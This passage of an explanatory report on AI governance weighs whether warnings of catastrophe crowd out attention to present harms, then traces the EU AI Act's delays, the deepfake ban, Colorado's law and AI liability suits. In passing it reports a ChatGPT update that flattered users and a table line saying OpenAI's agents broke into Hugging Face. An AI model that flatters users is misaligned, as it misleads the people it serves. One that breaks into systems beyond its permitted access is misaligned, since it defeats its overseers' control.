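| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
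| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that is clearly statistically significant. The other is a fall of 0.42 in May, which is the largest change in the table and only just misses significance. It did not recur in June. The June figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect on that question is unlikely, but a small one is possible. The results might disagree because the May sample was half British, or because each person in it rated one immediate harm instead of the whole list. Hoes and Gilardi call their findings on immediate harms "mixed" in the body of the article, which is more accurate than the flat denial in its title.

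People also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones. Taken literally, this means human extinction would matter about as much as biased software. Some participants were probably expressing general unease rather than answering the question about impact, so that row is weak evidence in either direction.

A more basic limitation is that the ratings did not make participants choose between dangers, since they could give every one a ten. Distraction is a problem only when something is scarce. The researchers also chose what each group read, whereas ordinarily an editor with room for one AI story has to choose between covering a wrongful arrest and covering the end of the world. Asking readers about their worries a few minutes later cannot show what the editor left out. The experiment is even less informative about funders and legislators, because they are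 few in number, answer to boards or voters, and hear from lobbyists.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence that talk of catastrophe does not distract individuals from present harm, but leaves open whether it diverts institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments, although the June study partly repeated the first two.

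### The polls of autumn 2026

The news in September 2026 was a tougher test of this question than five headlines. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, and the heads of rival companies had agreed that AI development should slow down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news about the slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

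People's more ordinary worries survived. In August, TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported that the main fear was still losing jobs to AI. In October an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked about several dangers, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the share of Americans who saw a "high risk" of each:

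| Danger | Share who saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Extinction came last after a month of warnings about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival, which seems to contradict this, but people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. Quinnipiac's respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order in a survey of 2,051 adults.

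People who fear extinction also do not seem to lose interest in other problems. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. In the October poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, while 66 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of greater inequality. If one fear pushed out the other, we might expect the party that worried more about extinction to worry less about inequality. However, party loyalty may explain much of this pattern, since President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax.

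The polls are a poor match for the harms in dispute. Job losses are partly a forecast, and hacking by AI has already happened but is also part of predictions of catastrophe. None of the five dangers is a wrongful arrest or an unfair decision about someone's benefits. The results cannot show whether talk of catastrophe has changed what pollsters think to ask.

### Comparing the money

The best-known figure in the argument about funding is the $336 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety research. Loi and colleagues took it from a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. They do not say which years it covers and give no total for work on ethics and accountability.

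Publicly disclosed grants for work on present harms include about $6.8 million that the Ford and MacArthur foundations gave between 2019 and 2023 to three organisations: DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League (which campaigns against biased software) and AI for the People. Open Philanthropy's figure is 50 times as large, but it covers one donor's grants to a whole field, while the $6.8 million covers two donors' grants to three groups. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on current harms, without saying when they would give it. Open Philanthropy's figure is less than twice that amount.

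Better accounting of funding would help only a little. Much research on AI ethics comes from university staff whose salaries don't appear in lists of AI grants, and journalists have uncovered some of the worst cases. Some alignment research, such as work on sycophancy, addresses harm to current users. A fair comparison would have to sort projects by what they study rather than by who paid for them.

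Changes over time are more useful than totals. The table divides each grant by the number of years it was meant to last.

| Funder and recipient | Grant made in 2021, per year | Grant made in 2023, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford to DAIR | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur to the Algorithmic Justice League | none listed | $250,000 |
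| MacArthur to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |
| MacArthur to DAIR | $500,000 | none listed |

The yearly total rises by about a third, from $1.05 million to $1.42 million. The table leaves out a $300,000 grant that Ford gave AI for the People in 2021, because its length is unclear. If it covered a single year, the increase almost disappears. Ford made its 2023 grants in August, three months after the extinction statement, but foundations plan far ahead and may have chosen the grants before the statement appeared. The figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding for ethics work, but they would not show a gradual decline.

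Funding for alignment more plausibly displaces work on present harm in public budgets than in private giving. A donor convinced that AI may end the world was probably never going to pay for a study of benefit claims. But governments also fund alignment. Loi and colleagues mention Britain's Alignment Project, whose backers include the British and Canadian government institutes for AI safety, companies and charities. A research ministry has one budget, and its officials do choose between alignment projects and studies of present harm.

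Loi and colleagues also looked at the jobs that OpenAI and Anthropic were advertising on 29 August 2025. They saw substantial resources going to speculative scenarios and fewer research posts on the effects of AI on society. The sample is small, covering two companies on one day, and job advertisements reflect the staff a company lacks as well as the work it values.

Even AI safety research focuses less on catastrophe than the argument assumes. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) say that safety and alignment work on generative AI has mostly covered discrimination and hate speech, harmful content, dangerous information, and malicious uses such as cyberattacks and child abuse. They criticize it for overlooking addiction and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. Both are present harms that the public discusses. Fear of extinction cannot easily explain why researchers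 would neglect addiction but study hate speech.

Warnings of catastrophe do not always attract money. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, recalls that a 2019 report warned of a respiratory pandemic that might kill 50 to 80 million people. The report put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person a year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them. The essay regards warnings of extinction from AI as sincere but wrong and counterproductive, though it agrees with people in AI safety that societies spend too little on preventing disasters.

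### What legislators did with their time

In October 2026, MIT Technology Review published an argument that lawmakers are passing industry-backed bills to prevent the worst outcomes from AI while everyday harms go unaddressed. Both claims can be checked against the record.

Some legislatures have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California (dating from before 2026), New York and Illinois that require safety frameworks, incident reports and more openness from developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Congress has done much less. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed proposals for audits of advanced developers, a compulsory "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence, but reported that nothing substantive was likely to pass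 soon because the House had one week left before its election break. Since WLRN was looking for responses to doomsday scenarios, its list is weak evidence that Congress is preoccupied with catastrophe.

Some bills are indeed industry-backed. Anthropic has been lobbying for a federal law that would let the government block a model only if it threatened to cause $1 billion in damage or to kill or injure more than 50 people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a company's loss of control over its AI. Robodebt, which unlawfully claimed more than US$1 billion, would not have qualified, and neither would the Grok images or the wrongful arrests.

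The bill, which is still only a proposal, could also hurt present victims directly. As Tom's Hardware describes it, no department, agency or officer except the Commerce Department could order a company to stop releasing a model. Read literally, this clause would prevent another regulator from withdrawing a model for undressing people in photographs. If Congress passed it, the critics would have a much stronger complaint than distraction, because a law about catastrophe would have removed a remedy for a present harm.

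Industry has also opposed laws of this kind, and the distraction argument has helped it. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes how Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill on advanced AI after members of Congress wrote to object that it neglected present problems such as workplace displacement. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called this "bad-faith whataboutism". The New Republic credits the letter with success, although a governor can have several reasons for a veto. The veto did nothing for the workers the letter mentioned. Newsom then set up a working group whose report informed California's present law.

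States are addressing some everyday harms from AI, so the claim that these harms go unaddressed is too strong. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reports that Rhode Island enacted safeguards for chatbots in June, while California legislators were advancing bills on audits, chatbots and privacy. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that by March, legislators in 44 states and Washington, D.C., had introduced more than 800 AI bills in the 2026 session. Most bills never become law, so that total is better evidence of legislators' interest than of protection for the public.

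PYMNTS also quotes Jeremy Kudon, who runs an industry group backed by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. He says that lawmakers became more interested in AI as an issue as the polls turned against it. If he is right, alarm about one danger may lead to bills about several. But as an industry lobbyist, he has a reason to attribute regulation to opinion polls.

Influence on what legislators hear about is harder to trace. Loi and colleagues point out that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of access to an important office, but not evidence that the office would otherwise have worked on wrongful arrests.

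### The evidence of 2023, three years later

People who doubted the distraction claim had gathered some evidence by the end of 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, even though extinction had been in the news for months. Several prominent ethics researchers, including Bender and Narayanan, had gained Twitter followers rapidly. A rough statistical model of Google searches linked interest in existential risk to more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer for copyright, with little clear effect on most other topics. The model controlled for general interest in AI, but it assumed that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely. The Bletchley summit gave some support to the distraction claim, since three of its four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to existential risk.

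Not all of these indicators still point in the same direction. Trump cancelled Biden's 2023 order in January 2025, and the federal proposals that WLRN lists are mostly about advanced systems. Talk of extinction can hardly have persuaded Trump to drop protections against bias, since he dismisses the risk of catastrophe too, so these changes don't look like displacement. The state laws on chatbots resemble Biden's order more closely, because they exist alongside laws on frontier models. Follower counts are now weak evidence, because the site's mix of users has changed along with its name and owner.

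Some of the evidence on grants should be easy to update. Ford's 2023 grant to DAIR was for two years and its grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was for three, so they should have ended in August 2025 and August 2026. Whether Ford renewed them, and for how much, would be better evidence about displacement than another estimate of Open Philanthropy's total.

### Data that would decide the matter

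A better experiment on attention would have participants read the headlines and then divide a fixed sum among a charity that helps people wrongly accused by software, a charity that studies catastrophic risk, and an option unrelated to AI. Including the unrelated option would show whether extra money for catastrophic risk came from the first charity or from the unrelated option.

Researchers could count newspaper stories about wrongful arrests that followed face-recognition searches, comparing the months before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, and again around Amodei's essay of September 2026. They would also need to count stories about wrongful arrests that involved no software, because crime coverage rises and falls for other reasons. A drop only in the face-recognition stories would be good evidence of distraction, especially if it happened both times.

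The best evidence on whether talk of catastrophe draws money from work on present harm would come from funders that support work on both. Their rejected applications would show which projects on discrimination nearly won a grant and what the funder supported instead. Foundations and research councils rarely publish this information, but they could share it with researchers in confidence.

To measure this in legislation, researchers would have to count enacted laws and committee hours by subject. The law firm Steptoe (2026) already groups state bills under headings that include civil liberties, employment and health care, which is a start. Comparing one state with another would be misleading, because a busy legislature passes more laws of every kind. It would be better to compare each state with its own past and see whether work on hiring or benefits software slowed while the legislature debated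 frontier models. Only three frontier-model laws have been enacted, so the sample is very small. Massachusetts was still considering its own bill in 2026, so researchers there could begin counting before the vote.

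## Why legislation arrives after the systems it governs

A count of enacted laws can show which subjects legislators worked on, but not whether they acted in time to protect anyone. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, but companies that sell software for screening job applicants or scoring borrowers will not have to meet the Act's main requirements until December 2027.

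Technology changes faster than law does, a lag that legal scholars call the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats it as a structural weakness of legal institutions, which suggests that electing more diligent legislators would not remove it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that while a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to regulate it well. Once the effects are clear, people have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his description of the early stage: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

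A legislator who examined the hospital scheduler before any clinic bought it would have seen an accurate program that did not use race or income. Its effect on poorer patients shows up only in waiting times, once a clinic is using it. By then the clinic may have cut staff hours to suit the fuller timetable, and ending the double-booking would mean hiring people back.

Collingridge thought regulation could still work despite the dilemma. He favoured controls that people can adapt as evidence comes in, such as a rule with a fixed review date or a regulator with the power to update a rule's details.

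Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) raises a different objection: that the pacing problem rests on technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by itself and society can only react. The objection has some merit, because companies decide when to release their products. OpenAI, for example, chose to release the flattering version of ChatGPT despite some testers' doubts. Part of any gap between a product and the law therefore results from business decisions, and companies could narrow it by moving more slowly, as Amodei has proposed.

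### Where the time goes

Legislators and regulators lose time at six stages:

- **Evidence.** Somebody has to notice a harm and show what caused it. Nobody outside the industry could show the bias in the American health software until researchers got hold of a hospital's records.
- **Drafting.** Officials have to describe the systems they want to regulate in words that will still fit some years later.
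- **Bargaining.** The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, signed the AI Act in June 2024, three years and two months after the Commission proposed it.
- **Transition.** Companies get time to adapt. The Act originally gave them two years for most duties.
- **Standards.** Engineers write technical documents that tell a company how to meet a general duty. The Commission asked for these in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025.
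- **Staffing.** Governments have to appoint and train people to enforce the rules. Fifteen months after the deadline for appointing national regulators, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not done so, and appointments in 11 other countries were temporary, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*.

The standards caused the most trouble. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Without the standards, companies have to work out for themselves what the law requires.

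Legislators had left the details to standards partly so that the Act would last. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes the Act as an attempt at "future-proof" law, flexible enough to stay useful as technology develops. But someone still had to fill in the details, and the standards committees used up some of the time saved in Parliament.

### The AI Act, date by date

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Its longest list of duties applies to "high-risk" systems. Some of these stand alone, such as software used in hiring, lending, education or policing. Others are built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

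The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter. Parliament and the Council added it while the bill was still under negotiation.

| Date | The law | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | ChatGPT is 19 months away |
| March 2023 | Parliament and the Council are still working on the bill | The pause letter asks companies not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4 |
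| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Four in ten American adults use generative AI |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply | Two months later, a ChatGPT update flatters users and encourages impulsive decisions |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply, without fines | Four months later, X users begin undressing strangers with Grok |
| July 2026 | An amendment postpones the high-risk duties | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
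| December 2027 and August 2028 | High-risk duties apply | Unknown |

The AI Act's first duties for high-risk systems will take effect more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed, while the progress in programming that Amodei describes took four years at most.

How long the law lagged behind depends on the kind of system.

| Kind of system | Start of the gap | EU rule applies | Gap |
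|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 years 8 months, or 3 years 8 months until fines |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | The Commission's proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | The Commission's proposal, April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

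These starting points understate the delay. General-purpose models existed before ChatGPT made them famous, and the Commission must have known about high-risk systems before it proposed rules for them.

The gap is shortest for the newest technology, general-purpose models. Slow bargaining helped here, because legislators had not finished the bill when ChatGPT appeared and could still add a chapter on these models. If they had passed the Act in early 2022, it would have left the models out, and covering them would have required an amendment.

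The longest gaps are for the systems that changed least. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most predictive software of this kind uses old statistical methods, so rapid technical change cannot be the main reason the rules for hiring software are late. A lack of standards and regulators explains more of the delay, and governments could have dealt with both earlier.

### The amendment of July 2026

By late 2025 it was clear that the support for the high-risk duties would not be ready by 2 August 2026, when the first of those duties were due to start. The Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. The final text is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. It delayed the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and moved those for systems in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

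Parliament and the Council blamed the postponement on late standards and late national authorities, which they said threatened to raise companies' costs considerably. The new dates are fixed and, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, do not depend on whether the standards are ready, so companies should not count on another extension. Legal 500 also warns against treating the whole Act as postponed, since the bans, the duties for general-purpose models and most of the transparency rules already apply.

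The 16-month delay will leave more products exempt from the high-risk duties even after those duties take effect. The duties do not apply to a system that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, unless its maker significantly changes the design. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that this exemption covers every later copy of the same type and model. If a company sells its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 and keeps the design the same, it could sell another copy in 2032 without meeting the duties, while a rival that launched in January 2028 would have to meet them from the start. Products meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if nobody changes them.

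The amendment also weakened companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. It let more organisations use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. That could help outsiders repeat what Obermeyer and colleagues did with the health software, since comparing the treatment of Black and white patients requires knowing each patient's race.

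Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment only gave the EU more time without fixing the real problem. Someone who thinks the duties are reasonable could also call the delay a failure, because workers and borrowers must wait longer for protection. Both criticisms assume that postponing a rule does not improve it. The text stays the same, but companies will find the rule easier to follow if the standards exist by the later date.

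### A ban in less than a year

The same amendment shows that legislators can act quickly. After X users made sexualised images of strangers with Grok in late 2025, the EU banned AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without consent, or sexual images of children. The law was in place a little over six months after the scandal began, and the ban took effect just over 11 months after it began, on 2 December 2026.

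Parliament and the Council banned companies from selling systems intended to make such images. The ban also covers systems that will foreseeably make them and lack reasonable safeguards, such as filters or limits on use. Users break the ban only if they set out to make the images. The fine can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

The ban became law faster than the rest of the Act, partly because it did not need its own bill. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that the Commission's proposal did not include the ban and that Parliament added it during the final negotiations. Those negotiations had to finish before August to postpone the high-risk duties in time, so the ban had an unusually firm deadline.

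It also dealt with a harm that people could describe. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of work on the global governance of AI, says that bans have historically been more effective than other approaches but that it is hard to specify the harm. The harm is easier to specify for intimate images than for unfair hiring, since hardly anyone defends making sexual pictures of a stranger without her consent. A hiring program may lawfully reject most applicants, so a regulator has to find out whether it rejected some of them for a bad reason.

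The victims also included people with influence. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that a German think tank found 50 members of the European Parliament associated with deepfake pornography. UA.News reports that the Grok pictures included one of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. This may not have changed any votes, but legislators could see that the harm was real without relying on researchers. By contrast, people whom software has wrongly refused a loan usually do not know it, and few of them are legislators.

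Even a ban on something almost everyone condemns needed long definitions. In their explanation, the legislators list the body parts that count as intimate and say that the ban does not cover realistic, partly nude pictures that show neither those parts nor sexual activity. The ban would therefore not seem to cover an ordinary picture of a politician in a bikini, although such pictures helped cause the outrage. So it would cover only some of the Grok images that researchers counted as sexualised.

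Enforcement has started slowly. On the day the ban began, nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible, according to the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta that day what they were doing about such apps. The Commission was still taking comments on its guidelines, with a deadline of 8 January 2027. Victims can complain to a regulator or go to court themselves, and going to court matters most in countries that have not yet appointed a regulator.

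Entrevue traces the spread of these tools to 2017. By that count, the EU took about nine years to ban them, though it moved quickly once the problem reached a large social network.

### Colorado and the frontier-model laws

In the United States, states have done most of the legislating. New York's RAISE Act, one of three state laws on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker.

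Colorado replaced its law on AI in important decisions before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the original in May 2024, but only after asking the legislature to reconsider it. It required companies to assess the effects of high-risk systems and guard against discrimination. Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI* gives its first start date as February 2026, which the state later moved to June. xAI and the US Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the law was due to begin, Polis signed a replacement that starts on 1 January 2027.

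Colorado's 2024 AI law therefore never protected anyone. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026), companies must instead tell people beforehand that an automated system will play a part in a decision about, for example, a job, a home or a loan. After a refusal or a similar setback, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can then ask for a review by someone with the authority to overrule the decision. A violation can cost up to $20,000, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

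Patient B might get an explanation under such a law if the clinic refused to see her. She probably wouldn't get one for a half-hour wait, since the law excludes low-stakes and routine decisions. A bias like the one in the health software could also go unnoticed, because no company has to look for discrimination in its results and each patient would learn only the reasons for her own case.

The replacement is stronger in some respects. It no longer exempts small businesses. It also cancels contract terms that protect a developer or user of AI from liability for its own discrimination, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). This partly addresses the liability problem the Joint Committee on Human Rights found in Britain.

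### Washington against the states

For more than a year, federal politicians have argued about whether to override state laws of this kind, a step called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

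In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the agency has no power to override state laws. The proposal is not a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

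The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act. It would apply to developers who use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, and would stop states from adding requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The threshold is easy to check, but dangerous models could fall below it if developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed making the bill a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

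The technology industry wants one national rule. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that overriding state laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue. The figure is weak evidence because it relies on CCIA's own assumptions about how quickly firms would adopt AI. The group's complaint about conflicting rules is stronger. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, described state laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it.

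At the same event, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a clause that would stop states from acting for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Federal rules that block state laws could slow regulation even if Congress meant well, because states can often amend their laws faster than Congress can amend federal ones.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may still move faster than Congress. Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto, so a federal law will probably need Trump's agreement. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, governors from both parties have asked Congress to deal with national and international risks and let states govern how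 AI is used in areas they already oversee. As of early December, Congress had not overridden any state AI law.

### The case for waiting

People who favour delay argue that a bad law may be worse than none. A piece in Lawfare argued that premature regulation does more damage than further study because legal mistakes are hard to undo. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* adds that regulators would waste their effort on any technology that failed before many people used it. A company that has spent heavily to comply with a badly designed rule may also defend it, since the rule keeps out new competitors.

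AEI's *The Value of Waiting* applies an idea from finance to legislation. In an uncertain market, the option to postpone an investment is valuable because a firm may learn more before committing. AEI argues that legislators should value their own option to wait, and that they lose less by waiting than people think because regulators and courts can already use older laws against harmful AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, warning that hurried rules for each new technology may displace general laws that have the advantage of applying to everyone.

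Opponents of waiting answer that delay harms people, since an applicant whom a biased program rejects in 2026 gains nothing from a better rule in 2028. The comparison with finance also tends to obscure a risk of waiting. An investor who waits can still act later, but a legislator may lose that choice once companies have built their business around a product. This is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, and the AI Act's exemption for older systems makes it part of the law.

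An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. A legislature is weighing the effects of a rule on hiring software over five years. A good rule would prevent 100 unfair rejections a year, while a bad one would cause 50, perhaps because employers would go back to worse methods. The legislators think a rule passed today is equally likely to be good or bad. If they wait a year, they will know how to write a good one.

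Lawmakers would prevent 400 unfair rejections over the remaining four years by waiting. If they act now, the number prevented depends on how long they take to fix a bad rule.

| Time needed to repair a bad rule | Rejections prevented on average if they act now | Rejections prevented if they wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 463 | 400 |
| 1 year | 425 | 400 |
| 2 years | 350 | 400 |
| 3 years | 275 | 400 |

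Acting now and waiting are equally good when a repair takes 16 months. If the legislature can correct the rule in less time, it should act now. But if it needed three years to learn how to write the rule, waiting would prevent only 200 rejections, and acting now would be better in every row.

Actual repairs to laws have taken both more and less than 16 months. The EU took less than eight months from proposing its amendment to signing it, while Colorado took two years to replace its law. The EU had the easier job because it mainly changed dates. Still, the example suggests that people worried about bad laws and people worried about late ones should want some of the same things, including review dates, regulators who can revise technical details, and records of what each rule has achieved.

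### When a law is too slow

Critics who call a law late usually compare its date with the technology's, which is unfair to legislators because nobody could have written sensible rules for Grok's image tool before anyone had thought of it. The comparison can also understate the delay, because a law protects nobody until someone can enforce it.

A fairer measure of legislative delay would begin when people knew enough about a harm to describe it in a rule and end when a victim or regulator could enforce that rule. It would exclude harms for which older laws already provided a remedy. It would also compare the actual law with one that legislators could realistically have passed sooner. The law came too late if the earlier version would have prevented more harm in the meantime than was avoided by taking extra time to improve the rules and let companies prepare.

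The delay in banning intimate images should be counted from well before Grok, since the tools for making them had been spreading since 2017. Legislators did not need nine years to work out what was wrong with these tools. The delay has not quite ended, because some countries still have no regulator in place. An earlier ban would have had few drawbacks compared with the harm it prevented, so the law probably came too late, even though it passed quickly in 2026.

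The delay to the high-risk duties is harder to judge. The Commission could describe the harms in 2021, but companies cannot easily comply without standards, and an unworkable rule might have protected few people. Whether the extra 16 months were worthwhile depends on how many of the missing standards exist and how many countries have permanent regulators by December 2027. If both are still missing, applicants and borrowers will have waited longer for protection with no benefit from the delay.

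## What existing law does in the meantime

People harmed by AI can sue without waiting for an AI statute. AEI's argument for postponing new rules depends on courts and regulators already being able to use older laws. Those laws determine who is liable for damage, force companies to hand over records, compensate victims and give other companies a reason to take care. By December 2026, American courts were hearing dozens of cases that would test whether laws written before chatbots can do this for AI.

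Most of these cases are at an early stage, when a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then provide a remedy. A claimant who wins at this stage has not yet proved any of those allegations.

### What a claimant has to prove

| Branch of law | What a claimant must usually prove | Where AI makes this hard |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Someone treated her worse because of a protected trait such as race, or used a method that put people with that trait at an unjustified disadvantage | Applicants rarely know that software scored them, or how it scored anyone else |
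| Consumer protection | A company misled customers or treated them unfairly | A chatbot may answer safely in one conversation and dangerously in the next, so both sides can find examples |
| Data protection | An organisation handled her personal data unlawfully and, if she wants compensation, this caused her damage | A model may have absorbed the data in training, or the organisation may have guessed them from other facts |
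| Product liability | A product was defective, and the defect caused an injury | Nobody can point to the piece of programming behind an answer, and the user's own decisions come between the answer and the injury |

All four branches share another difficulty. One company may train a model, a second may build a product with it, and a third may use the product on the public. Each can say that one of the others caused the harm.

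In American courts, the main remedy for secrecy is discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other its relevant records. Discovery can only produce records that exist, and according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the chatbot cases will probably depend largely on internal safety tests and on what companies knew.

European data-protection law can help people get information without a lawsuit. Anyone subject to an important decision made by software alone can ask for meaningful information about how the software reached it. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it added that the explanation must be understandable to the person. A borrower could use these rights to learn why a lender refused her, but she would still have to prove damage to get compensation.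 The United States has no general federal law of this kind, so claimants there rely on state statutes and on federal protection for children's data.

EU law on defective products is also about to change. A 2024 directive treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect if a company withholds evidence that the court has ordered it to produce. It applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so people harmed by earlier products cannot rely on it.

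### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has disabilities, sued the company in February 2023. He says that employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) notes that he sued the supplier, not the employers. Workday calls the claims false and told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that its tools look only at qualifications and that its customers control their own hiring.

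Mobley's main legal theory is disparate impact, under which an apparently neutral method can be unlawful because of its results. For claims about race or sex, the claimant must first show that a particular method disadvantages a protected group. The employer can then defend the method as job-related and necessary to the business. Even if that defense succeeds, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that the claimants need not prove intentional discrimination, which helps them because Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination in 2024. President Trump issued an order in 2025 against federal agencies' use of the theory, but private claimants can still use it.

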